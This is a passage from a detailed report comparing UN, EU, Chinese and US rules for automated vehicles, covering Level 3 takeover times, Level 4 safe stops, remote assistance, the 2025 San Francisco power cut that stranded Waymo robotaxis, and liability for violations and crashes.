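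The 10 seconds also don't help with a sudden obstacle. A car approved for 120 km/h has to detect objects at least 130 metres ahead, and at that speed it covers the distance in 3.9 seconds. It could hit a wreck before it had to escalate the warning. Regulation 157 therefore requires the system itself to stop for a blocked lane. The system hands control to the driver for problems it can cope with for a while, such as fading lane markings or worsening rain.

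Severe failures are an exception. The car may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately if an essential computer fails or if the car loses its brakes, its power supply or the air in a tyre. The manufacturer must declare in advance which failures allow this. The car must still try to let the driver take over safely, but the driver may have far less than 10 seconds.

### Confirming that the driver has control

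Regulation 157 is meant to prevent the car from handing control to a driver who has grabbed the wheel but not yet looked at the road, as someone who wakes with a start might do.

If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request to take over, the car may switch the system off only after confirming that she is attentive. She counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead, is looking at the rear-view mirrors, or has her head turned mainly towards the driving task.

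The driver can also take over by steering firmly, or by braking or accelerating while she holds the wheel. If she brakes without holding it, the car slows down but keeps steering, and prompts her to take over. An off switch must be hard to trigger by accident, for example by requiring a double press. The car must also make sure she has control of the steering when she uses the switch.

Once the system is off, the car must not switch itself to a Level 2 mode that continues to steer or control the speed, because the driver might think the car was still driving itself. The car may reduce its steering help gradually while the driver gets used to steering again, and emergency braking stays on.

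To protect the driver from a panicked reaction, the system may also weaken or ignore steering or braking that would cause an imminent collision. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay handing back control until the danger has passed.

Regulation 185 defines more broadly where an attentive driver looks. Its draft referred to the "driving task relevant area", and an April 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs divided this area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Depending on the situation, the driver might need to check only one of these zones or several. Including the side windows makes sense because the regulation covers junctions. Looking at the instrument display is weaker evidence of attention, since the driver may only be reading the warning.

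China's February draft let the driver or another fallback user in the driver's seat take control, according to Sidley. The final standard also requires the car to let the user intervene after it has begun the minimal risk manoeuvre. Regulation 157 allows this too.

### If the driver does not respond

Under Regulation 157, the car must choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most in the circumstances. That could be an emergency bay, the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or its own lane.

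A system that drives at more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre. A slower system does not need this ability, so it may have to stop in its lane. The car should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on except while it indicates a lane change.

The regulation allows smaller gaps for these lane changes than for routine ones. A driver approaching from behind might have to brake at up to 3.7 m/s², compared with 3 m/s² for a routine lane change. If the car is moving towards the hard shoulder or a slower lane, the gap may be as short as the distance the car covers in half a second, instead of one second. The drafters accepted a brief extra risk to others to get the car out of the way.

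Stopping in a traffic lane can be dangerous even if the car does it perfectly. The UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* lists a vehicle that stops in its lane as a risk to vehicles approaching from behind. On a motorway, a following driver may be travelling at 120 km/h and not expecting a stationary car.

China is stricter on this point. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the final GB 44721-2026 describes these requirements for a Level 3 car:

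- It must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.
- It must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic.
- It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes a roadside stop unsafe.
- It must switch on its hazard lights.
- The user can reactivate the system only after restarting the vehicle.

The last two match Regulation 157. The requirement to change lanes is tighter, because the summary mentions no exception for slow systems. This could affect the Changan model that is allowed to drive itself in a single lane at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing. GB 44721-2026 applies to all vehicle types from 1 July 2028, according to the same summary. To keep offering the function on new cars after that date, Changan would have to show that the car can leave its lane to stop, even if it never changes lanes in normal use.

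China's standard requires the car to begin the manoeuvre after a missed request and also in conditions that the manufacturer has identified in its safety case. The summary contains no equivalent of the 10-second minimum, so China may let the manufacturer set the waiting time.

| Step | Regulation 157 | China compared with Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| User training | No requirement in the main text | Tighter: training and a renewable reading confirmation |
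| Driver monitoring | Two signs within 30 s; request after a 15 s warning | Similar duty; limits are in the final text |
| Escalation | Within 4 s | Same |
| Wait before the manoeuvre | At least 10 s, except after a severe failure | Apparently open |
| Ability to change lanes to stop | Required above 60 km/h | Tighter: required of every Level 3 system |
| Restart after the stop | Only after a new engine start | Same |

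These duties make a Chinese Level 3 car more like a Level 4 car, as *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* noted about the February version.

Older summaries of Regulation 185 may be unreliable on this step. GlobalAutoRegs reports that UN experts amended the regulation's fallback requirements shortly before the June 2026 vote.

### Europe uses the UN times, and the US has none

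Level 3 cars in the EU follow Regulation 157, so the 4-second and 10-second limits apply there.

In the United States, no federal standard specifies how much time a driver must get to take over, how the car should monitor them or where it should stop. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft of GTR 26, including its provisions on how users and systems interact. It said the comments could inform future US rules.

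**Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot**

Approval of Level 3 cars in the US has so far depended on the states. Mercedes-Benz first obtained approval in Nevada in January 2023, by certifying that its Drive Pilot system met the state's law on automated vehicles. Nevada did not run its own driving test like those in a UN approval.

California required a permit, which its Department of Motor Vehicles issued in June 2023. The permit limited Drive Pilot to certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour (64 km/h). Drivers had to watch a video about the system before using it, a simple version of the training that China now requires.

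California law requires an automated vehicle to alert its operator to a failure and to be able to stop completely if the operator does not take control. The law does not specify how many seconds the operator should have or whether the car must leave its lane.

Mercedes gave American drivers about 10 seconds to take back control. It had won German approval under Regulation 157 in December 2021, before it applied in either state, so the UN rule probably shaped its American system as well. But another manufacturer could choose a shorter time without breaking any federal standard.

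Drive Pilot's low speed made the hand-off easier. At 64 km/h, a car travels 178 metres in 10 seconds and another 40 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². That total is less than half the distance a car would cover in the same sequence from 120 km/h.

With state approval, Mercedes offered its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in the US on its S-Class and EQS models. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that Mercedes would leave the system out of the updated S-Class for the time being because demand was weak and costs were high.

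### Are 10 seconds enough?

In most experiments, ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take over, but not for all of them. Hua and colleagues concluded in their 2025 review that about 7 seconds may allow a driver to take over safely, but they found no universally accepted threshold because the time needed depends on the road, what the driver was doing and the driver's state of mind.

In the largest comparison of experiments, Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators, and analysed 520 average takeover times. The overall average was 2.7 seconds, well within the UN limit, but the averages for individual groups ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone.

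An average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they matter most for safety. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers on a simulated motorway at 70 miles per hour (113 km/h). The car prompted them to take over when there was no emergency, and they could take as long as they needed. Each driver did this both while watching the road and while reading. The median time was about 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

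Under Regulation 157, the slowest driver in that experiment would have taken over too late. At 120 km/h, the car could have started to slow down after 10 seconds and stopped after about 18. The driver had no reason to hurry, and an escalating alarm would probably have produced a faster response. Even so, the experiment supports the UN's decision to make the car stop if the driver doesn't respond in time, since no practical time limit would be long enough for everyone.

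These times measure when drivers took control, not how well they then drove. Gold and colleagues (2013) compared drivers who had either 5 or 7 seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with 5 seconds acted sooner but generally made worse decisions. A driver who takes the wheel after 2 seconds may therefore be less safe than one who checks the mirrors first and takes it after 6.

Hua and colleagues found that 10 seconds are often enough for a driver to take over after an undemanding activity. Drivers may need longer in a city, when an obstacle appears suddenly, or after a fully absorbing activity. This is a reason for caution about Level 3 systems on city streets, which Regulation 185 will allow. A manufacturer that simply reused the 10 seconds from the motorway rule there would have weak evidence for its safety case.

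Experiments may also overstate how prepared drivers are. Participants know researchers are watching them, and many expect a takeover request within the hour. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, people responded faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, but a real driver might go months without one. That finding is a stronger argument for training drivers with a practice takeover than for having them confirm that they have read the manual.

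### Does Level 3 ask too much of people?

Critics object that Level 3 encourages drivers to stop paying attention, then depends on them when the car has a problem. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, describes an "automation paradox" in which drivers become less attentive as a system becomes more capable. However, ETSC was criticising hands-off Level 2 systems, whose drivers must watch the road throughout and may have to intervene in a split second.

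Level 3 solves part of that problem. The commuter does not have to supervise the car, and she normally has at least 10 seconds to respond. But she knows less about the traffic when the request comes, because the rules allow her to look away.

Some people will not meet even the lower demands of Level 3. Hua and colleagues describe studies in which users slept, left the driver's seat or drove under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Others may misunderstand the car's messages. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, warned in 2019 that drivers misread unclear ones.

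Defenders of Level 3 answer that the rules already assume people will fail. The car monitors the driver's seat, belt and eyes, so it can detect a driver who has climbed into the back or fallen asleep. If the driver ignores every warning, the car stops. They argue that the driver makes the trip more convenient by handling situations the car cannot, but that the car does not need her to prevent a crash.

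This is a good answer for a driver who does not respond, especially in slow traffic, where a car that stops in its lane from 40 km/h in a queue causes a nuisance and some risk. The answer is weaker at 130 km/h, because stopping in a live lane could lead to a serious collision. China's requirement to aim for the roadside makes it more convincing, provided that the road has somewhere to stop.

The safe stop protects a driver who responds badly much less. Once the commuter has taken the wheel and glanced at the road, the system switches off, even if she has not noticed the lorry beside her. Monitoring her eyes cannot show whether she has understood the situation. Similarly, the drunk driver is awake, looking ahead and quick to take over, but not fit to drive. The regulation lets the system suppress dangerous steering, but this helps only while the system is still on.

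The other weak point is severe failures, such as a burst tyre, which may require an immediate response. The 10-second minimum does not apply to them. The car itself has to start dealing with the failure, because a driver who was just watching a film is unlikely to do it well.

Level 3 therefore seems workable on motorways at low speeds, where a mistake by the car or the driver has milder consequences. Whether it would also work at 130 km/h or on city streets depends on how much the car can do without its driver. Few Level 3 cars have been on the road, and most takeover experiments took place in simulators. Records of real takeover requests, including how long drivers took to regain control and how they drove in the next minute, would show whether 10 seconds are enough on the road.

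## What must a Level 4 vehicle do when no one can take over?

A Level 4 vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop when it fails or reaches the limits of its operational design domain. The EU requires it to stop in the safest possible place, and lets a person assist it remotely but not drive it. China also permits remote assistance, but the system may not rely on it to perform the driving task. The UN texts set out similar duties in less detail. US federal law has no general rule, and states fill part of the gap.

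Suppose a robotaxi with no steering wheel is carrying a passenger through a city at 50 km/h when one of its main computers fails.

### Where and how it stops

EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires a minimal risk manoeuvre when a failure prevents the system from driving or when the vehicle reaches the edge of its operational design domain. After a crash, the vehicle must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition.

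The European Commission wants the vehicle to brake at no more than 4 m/s² if possible. From 50 km/h, the vehicle would then need at least 24 metres and 3.5 seconds to stop. It may brake harder after a severe failure. If the failure affects the brakes or steering, the system has to plan the stop around their remaining performance.

The "safest possible place" depends on the traffic and the road. The robotaxi might pull into a side street if its backup computer can make the turn, or stop in its lane if not. The regulation does not rank these places, so the approval authority has to judge whether the manufacturer's choices are good enough.

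The system must also anticipate when it will leave its domain. A robotaxi that cannot drive in heavy snow, for example, should look for a safe place to stop before the snow becomes too heavy.

The redundancy rules in China's June draft were meant to ensure that a vehicle could still stop safely after any single fault. The clearest published detail on where to stop concerns Level 3 cars, which must try to stop at the roadside. A weaker requirement for Level 4 would make little sense, but manufacturers need to check the final text for the exact wording.

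The UN draft required a system to reach a minimal risk condition where necessary and to avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic, according to Consumer Reports (2026). A May 2026 proposal to amend the draft GTR 26, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, listed the same 4 m/s² figure in an annex table on this kind of fallback.

The UN text does not define an unsafe place to stop, as SAE International pointed out in an April 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. SAE also said that a manufacturer would not have to report a vehicle that reached its minimal risk condition in an unsafe place, or that came into conflict with other traffic while reaching that condition.

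This is a serious gap because a robotaxi can stop successfully and still create a hazard, for example by stopping on a level crossing or blocking the exit of a fire station.

**Starting again**

In the EU, a vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. A robotaxi that stopped because of fog could therefore restart without human approval once its checks confirmed that visibility was good enough. After a crash, the system must have the same kind of confirmation that the vehicle is safe to operate before it resumes normal driving.

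The European Commission added two exceptions for automated valet parking in March 2026. A parking car may continue if a brief positioning error made it wrongly appear to have left its domain. A driver may also switch the car to manual mode and drive it away.

### Warnings, doors and passengers

The EU requires the robotaxi to alert its passenger and other road users that it is about to stop, for example by switching on its hazard lights. The robotaxi must also alert the people inside to a major failure as soon as it detects one.

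A passenger can also ask the vehicle to stop. This triggers a minimal risk manoeuvre, so the robotaxi looks for a safe place to stop instead of braking on the spot. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock when it is safe, and passengers must be able to leave through the doors or an emergency exit once the vehicle is stationary.

If the manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator, the vehicle also needs:

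- an audio and video link that passengers can use to call the operator
- cameras that show the operator the cabin and the vehicle's surroundings
- powered doors that the operator can open remotely.

The cameras matter because the person best placed to decide whether to open the doors may be a remote operator in another city, who needs to see the situation. A passenger who smells smoke should get out quickly, but one who is just impatient could step into moving traffic. If a manufacturer's safety concept has no remote operator, this equipment is not required, and passengers have only the vehicle's own messages and the exit.

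The published summaries of China's standard cover clear signals and information for users but include no comparable list for doors and exits. In the United States, the SELF DRIVE Act's passenger provisions are still only proposed.

### Police, fire crews and ambulances

A police officer who wants a car moved usually speaks to the driver. If the car has no driver, the system has to understand the officer's signals, or the officer needs a way to reach someone who can help.

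The EU requires vehicles to detect emergency vehicles and police officers, respond to them and interact with them safely. The manufacturer must also explain in the operating manual what public authorities should do if the vehicle fails.

China's February draft required Level 4 vehicles to give way to police, fire and other emergency services and to be able to communicate with law enforcement, according to EVMagz. Officers may also get a visual cue from blue-green lamps. MIIT proposed these in October 2026 for vehicles with a Level 3 or higher system, with requirements linked to when the system is active, *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports. The public can comment until 19 December.

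Consumer Reports described the draft of GTR 26 as requiring an "appropriate reaction to priority vehicles". That covers an ambulance with its siren on, but it gives manufacturers little guidance on how a car should respond to a firefighter waving it away from a hose.

In the United States, NHTSA is taking comments on its updated voluntary guidance until 31 July 2027. The guidance may include a chapter on emergency responders. NHTSA may extend that deadline, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but can release draft chapters one at a time.

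Since July 2026, California law has required driverless vehicles to carry a two-way link so that emergency officials near a vehicle can speak to a remote operator. Officials can also tell a company to keep its vehicles out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes.

Consumer Reports wants any federal rules to leave such powers with states and cities, because their officials deal with automated vehicles at fire scenes and outside schools. In its December 2024 survey, 52% of US adults thought local governments should keep the power to decide whether and how the vehicles may use their roads, and 21% disagreed. A national carmaker would reasonably prefer one set of rules for the vehicle's equipment, but local officials have to decide whether to close a particular street.

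### Remote assistance and remote driving

A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, and a remote driver controls it. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) separates the two by who senses, plans and acts:

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The vehicle's system, with help from the remote person | The remote person, perhaps with help from the vehicle |
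| Planning | The remote person may contribute, and the vehicle may check or change the plan | Mainly the remote person |
| Steering and braking | The vehicle's system | The remote person |
| Watching the vehicle | When the vehicle needs help | Throughout the drive |

A person at a control-room desk with a steering wheel may only be giving advice, so the equipment alone does not show whether that person is driving the vehicle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes how remote assistants in current robotaxi services typically use a mouse and keyboard to suggest points for the vehicle to drive through, while the system still steers and brakes.

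Remote driving depends much more on the connection. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 7 metres during a half-second delay in the video and controls. If the connection fails completely, the vehicle has to stop on its own.

**What the EU lets an operator do**

The EU calls the remote person a "remote intervention operator" and states that this person "shall not drive" the vehicle. If it is safe, the operator may:

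- switch the system on, restart it or switch it off
- ask it to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre
- confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary
- ask it to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h after a minimal risk manoeuvre
- change the route or stopping points
- help passengers in certain situations.

The low-speed move is useful for a stranded robotaxi. If enough of its equipment still works, the operator can ask it to clear a junction, but the system itself has to do the driving. It would cover 50 metres in 30 seconds.

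**What China's rule excludes**

SAE International defines remote assistance as help for a system in "a situation it cannot manage". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* questions this wording because such a situation could create an unreasonable risk.

A vehicle can be stuck without being unsafe. A robotaxi behind a badly parked lorry, for example, can wait safely until someone suggests a way round. But a robotaxi that needs a person to tell it whether there is a child in the road is unsafe, because the answer might arrive too late.

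China's standard does not allow a Level 4 vehicle to depend on a remote connection to drive or stop safely. An examiner could test this by cutting the connection at the worst moment and checking whether the vehicle still drives or stops safely.

Local rules in China can provide for remote control as an extra layer. Chongqing's legislation on connected vehicles, in force since 1 November 2026, expressly includes a safety officer taking over a vehicle through a cloud platform. A manufacturer seeking approval under GB 44721-2026 could offer this function, but could not use it to compensate for a system that cannot drive safely on its own.

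**Undefined terms at the UN**

The draft of Regulation 185 referred to remote functions 19 times but defined only "remote termination". WMG, an engineering research group at the University of Warwick, pointed this out in April 2026 and asked UN experts to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Without common definitions, approval authorities could disagree about whether a function counts as assistance or driving.

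Industry standards offer some definitions of remote support. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) covers only remote assistance. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a standard for low-speed Level 4 vehicles, also covers remote driving under very limited conditions.

SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) covers how companies should train, qualify and assess the remote assistants who give this advice. American companies may follow it, but no general federal rule requires them to or limits how many vehicles one assistant may support.

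### Vehicles that people can also drive

In the EU, a dual mode vehicle may switch between manual and automated driving only when it is stationary. A lorry driver could drive from a depot to a motorway service area, stop there and switch on the automated system, but could not switch it on while joining the motorway.

China's standard also covers systems that may return control only when the vehicle is stationary. This is probably because a Level 4 vehicle may be unable to detect whether the person in the driver's seat is fit to drive. That person may be asleep or drunk, which is acceptable for a passenger. EU rules do not require fully automated vehicles to monitor whether a driver is available, so a handover at speed would be risky.

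A Level 3 car can hand control to the driver while moving because it must first check that the driver is attentive. A Level 4 vehicle with the same monitoring could arguably do this safely too, which would avoid an unnecessary stop beside a motorway. China's approach would allow this if the restriction covers only some systems. The EU's rule is simpler to check, but it makes a motorway system for commuters less practical.

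The EU has separate rules for manual driving at up to 6 km/h. A robotaxi without a driver's seat may have a manual mode limited to this speed for maintenance, or for moving it after a minimal risk manoeuvre. The person in control can walk beside the vehicle with a handheld remote control, but must stay within 10 metres and keep the vehicle in direct view. The vehicle must still detect obstacles and help the person stop in time, unless the relevant equipment has failed.

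### Shanghai: how quickly must help arrive?

A vehicle standard can require a robotaxi to stop safely, but someone may still have to retrieve it after it stops. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviewed incidents in which automated vehicles failed, and found that in many of them, police or fire crews who usually had other work to do had to contact remote assistance or disable the automated system by hand.

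Under Shanghai's measures for testing and demonstration, a driverless vehicle that becomes immobilised must carry out a minimal risk response, and the company must dispatch staff to it within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Companies should check in the Chinese text whether staff must arrive within 15 minutes or only set out, because the difference could be large in heavy traffic.

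Shanghai also requires one remote safety officer for each vehicle by default, but with approval, one officer may supervise up to three. Jiangmen requires at least one officer for every three vehicles.

These ratios are expensive because, at one officer per vehicle, a robotaxi company needs as many people on duty as a taxi company has drivers. The rule is easier to defend for a new service, whose weaknesses nobody knows yet, than for one with years of good results. Shanghai can relax it for individual companies without changing the national vehicle standard.

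### When the traffic lights went out in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Many Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it should proceed. The power cut led to so many requests at once that some cars had to wait, which added to the congestion.

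This can happen quickly. Suppose 300 robotaxis share 10 assistants and each request takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car normally asks for help once an hour, the assistants receive only 5 requests a minute.

During a power cut, each moving car might send a request every 10 minutes. The assistants then receive 30 requests a minute, so the queue at first grows by 10 cars a minute. Because waiting cars send no new requests, the queue levels off at about 100 stationary cars. Each car then waits about five minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

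The Chinese, UN and EU rules did not apply in California, but the same event would have raised different questions under each of them:

| Rules | How they bear on the event |
|---|---|
| China: GB 44721-2026 | Does a car that will not cross without an answer rely on remote assistance to drive? |
| UN: Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | Did the cars disrupt traffic unreasonably? |
| EU: Regulation 2022/1426 | An operator may confirm a manoeuvre while the car is stationary, but the car must also adapt to traffic and avoid disrupting it |
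| US federal law | No general rule on stranded vehicles; a stop without a crash needs no crash report |
| California | The law on communication links and closed areas had not yet taken effect |
| Shanghai's 2026 measures | Staff dispatched to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes; at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles |

The rules on minimal risk manoeuvres might not have helped much. A car waiting for a reply has not necessarily failed or left its domain, so the manufacturer could argue that the car was still driving normally. If the stop did count as a minimal risk condition, the gap SAE International identified in the UN text would matter, because a bad stopping place alone would not require a report.

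China's rule sets the more useful test. Waymo's cars could often cross a junction by themselves when the traffic lights were out, which suggests that asking for help was a precaution and not essential to the driving task. That argument is weaker for a car that stayed put until someone answered. Inspectors would have to decide whether waiting was a safe response or evidence that the system could not drive there by itself.

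Under Shanghai's staffing rule, the 300 cars in the example would have had 100 officers. About 15 would have been busy answering requests at any time, so hardly any car would have had to wait. The 15-minute rule would have been harder to meet, because the recovery crews would have been stuck in the same traffic.

Approval tests usually examine one vehicle at a time, and a single Waymo car might well have passed a test at a junction where the traffic lights were out. A better test would simulate hundreds of simultaneous requests for remote help over a slow or broken phone network and measure how many cars blocked the road.

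## Who answers for violations and crashes while the system drives?

A draft Chinese law would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations committed while an automated driving system is active. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper and the keeper's insurer normally compensate crash victims, even if the system was driving. US states handle most crash claims under ordinary injury law. California police can send a driverless car's manufacturer a notice of a violation, which is not a fine.

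A vehicle standard sets out how control passes between the system and the person, but traffic, injury and criminal law determine who is responsible, and they may treat the handover differently. For example, UN Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 system to keep driving until the person has properly taken over, but under Germany's Road Traffic Act, the person who switched the system on still counts as the driver during that time.

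### China: the manufacturer would answer for violations

China's Road Traffic Safety Law dates from 2003 and has had only three limited amendments, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026). The legislature first discussed a full revision on 25 August 2026, published the draft on 28 August and took comments until 26 September. It was still a draft on 21 November, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Chinese bills usually go through three readings, so the text may change.

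Under the draft, if a vehicle breaks a traffic rule while its automated system is active, the police deal with the manufacturer or importer. A company that says the system had nothing to do with the violation has to prove it. If a Level 3 car were caught speeding, the manufacturer might use the car's records to show that the driver had pressed the accelerator.

Putting the burden of proof on the company is reasonable because the company has the records and understands the software. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor, says in China Youth Daily's *为自动驾驶划定安全红线* (2026) that blaming a driver makes little sense when the system was driving. He expects the rule to reassure buyers.

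The rule does not apply when the automated system is off, or to cars that have only driver assistance. Drivers of those cars remain responsible, as the Supreme People's Court confirmed in February in a set of criminal cases that guide lower courts (Xinhua, *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech*, 2026).

The draft leaves the penalty for manufacturers unclear. Its general fines for moving violations are 50 to 200 yuan, or up to 500 in serious cases, but they apply to drivers, owners and managers of vehicles. The Ministry of Public Security would have to work out the details with other departments. The authorities' proposed power to suspend an unsafe system would be a much stronger incentive for a carmaker than a 500-yuan fine.

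It is also unclear who would answer for a robotaxi if one company built the car and another supplied the driving system. The draft names the manufacturer and the importer, but not the software supplier or the company running the service.

Until the revision passes, the existing law, written for human drivers, applies. Some cities have made their own rules. Under Shenzhen's 2022 regulations, the police deal with the driver if there is one, and with the owner or manager if the vehicle is fully automated and has no driver. The national draft would shift responsibility for a Level 3 violation from the driver to the manufacturer.

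### Who pays after a crash in China?

The draft's rule on violations does not determine who compensates an injured person. As under the current law, the compulsory insurer would pay first, up to a limit. If two motor vehicles collided, the parties would then share the rest according to fault. If a vehicle hit a pedestrian who was not at fault, the vehicle's side would pay, but the draft does not specify whether that means the owner, the user or the manufacturer when the system was driving.

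The draft also requires liability insurance for automated vehicles and leaves the details to the State Council, China's cabinet. Those details could determine whether owners or manufacturers pay the premiums.

In an opinion of 7 September 2026 on disputes involving artificial intelligence, the Supreme People's Court told judges to apply the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law to crashes involving automated vehicles or driver assistance. If a defect in the vehicle caused the crash, the victim can claim from the producer or the seller.

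If a defect and a driver's mistake both contributed to a crash, the opinion also lets victims pursue the driver and the manufacturer or seller at the same time, according to Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination*. However, this passage is about vehicles with driver assistance. A court could reach the same result for a Level 3 car under the Civil Code, but the opinion does not state this directly.

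Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is a policy document that guides courts in applying existing law and does not create new law. Under its general rule, a victim of harm caused by AI must prove fault unless another law provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, and whether the parties could foresee and control the risk.

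Product liability is one of the exceptions. A victim who claims from the producer has to show a defect, harm and a causal link, but not carelessness. Under the Product Quality Law, a product that fails a mandatory safety standard is defective. From July 2027, a breach of GB 44721-2026 could therefore help a crash victim in court, as well as lead to the manufacturer losing its approval.

Proving a breach usually requires data that the victim does not have. The opinion lets courts order manufacturers, sellers, operators and others who control the data to hand over true and complete records if they are needed to find the cause. The draft traffic law would give the police similar access and require manufacturers to cooperate with crash investigations.

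**Criminal liability**

Chinese legal scholars doubt that existing criminal law fits these crashes. In *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, an article on manufacturers' criminal liability, Pi Yong argues that a person who takes over too late to change the outcome commits no traffic crime unless the legislature creates a special rule. Pi wants manufacturers to be responsible for safety throughout a vehicle's use, with criminal penalties for serious failures.

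Wei Chao similarly argues in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责* that users may rely on the system and should not face criminal liability for a design defect, but that a manufacturer can if it created an unlawful risk. Wei adds that being unable to explain the algorithm's decision does not excuse the manufacturer.

### Europe: the insurer first, then perhaps the manufacturer

Each country's own law, not the UN vehicle regulations, decides the driver's duties and most questions of compensation after a crash. The regulations affect the evidence by requiring vehicles to record data, and they give courts a benchmark for judging a vehicle's design.

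**Germany**

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, the vehicle's keeper is liable for injury and damage arising from its operation, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The keeper is usually the person who runs the vehicle and pays for it. Compulsory insurance covers this liability, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer. The keeper's liability for deaths and injuries in one crash is limited to €5 million, or €10 million if the use of an automated driving function caused the harm.

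The driver is also liable, unless they can show they were not at fault. A Level 3 driver may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over "without delay" when the system signals them to. The driver must also take over if it is obvious that the system can no longer work as intended.

The act does not define "without delay" in seconds. Under Czech law, the driver of a Level 3 car must be ready to take over within ten seconds of a request, according to *Autonomous driving is coming to the Czech Republic*, an article from the legal-services company Dostupný advokát.

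German law also requires the car to store the time and its position whenever control changes, the system asks the driver to take over or a technical fault occurs. The keeper must make this data available to a crash victim who needs it for a claim.

The insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This spares the victim a long dispute about software, though the insurer may still have to prove a defect.

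**The revised Product Liability Directive**

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make claims over defective products easier. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so two cars of the same model may come under different rules.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update it controls, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

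The victim must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive helps in several ways:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible.
- If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective.
- The same presumption applies if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
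- If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court may have to presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not damage to property used only for work. An injured lorry driver could therefore claim under it, but a haulage company could not claim for the damaged lorry.

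### The United States: state injury law

In the United States, a crash victim normally sues under state law. The victim usually sues a driver for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care, and may sue a manufacturer for a defective design or inadequate warnings. Under the Vehicle Safety Act, complying with a federal standard does not protect a manufacturer from these claims.

State juries often divide fault between several parties. Suppose a California jury finds the driver 30% at fault and the manufacturer 70%, and awards $600,000 for medical bills and lost wages plus $400,000 for pain and suffering. The victim can collect the whole $600,000 from either party. Each owes only its own share of the $400,000, which is $120,000 for the driver.

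Manufacturers can face large verdicts even when the driver was supposed to be watching the road. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that a federal court in Florida upheld a $243 million verdict against Tesla over a crash involving Autopilot, its Level 2 system. A Level 3 manufacturer would find it harder to blame the driver for looking away, because its system is designed to let drivers do that.

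**Traffic tickets in California**

Parking tickets go to a vehicle's registered owner, so California cities could already send them to robotaxi companies. Tickets for moving violations were harder to issue because they required a human driver. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not ticket it.

Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a vehicle breaks a traffic rule with its automated system on. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), normally within 72 hours. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the DMV can investigate and can restrict or suspend the company's permit.

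For a large company, a threat to its permit matters more than a traffic fine would. But the threat's effect depends on whether the DMV acts, and people who see a robotaxi run a red light may reasonably wonder why its owner pays nothing when a human driver would be fined.

Texas treats the owner of the automated system as the operator when applying traffic law, so police there can cite a robotaxi company directly.

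A Level 3 driver's legal position in California is less clear. State law treats the person in the driver's seat as the vehicle's operator even when the system is on, so an officer might have grounds both to ticket the driver and to send the manufacturer a notice.

### Eight seconds on the motorway

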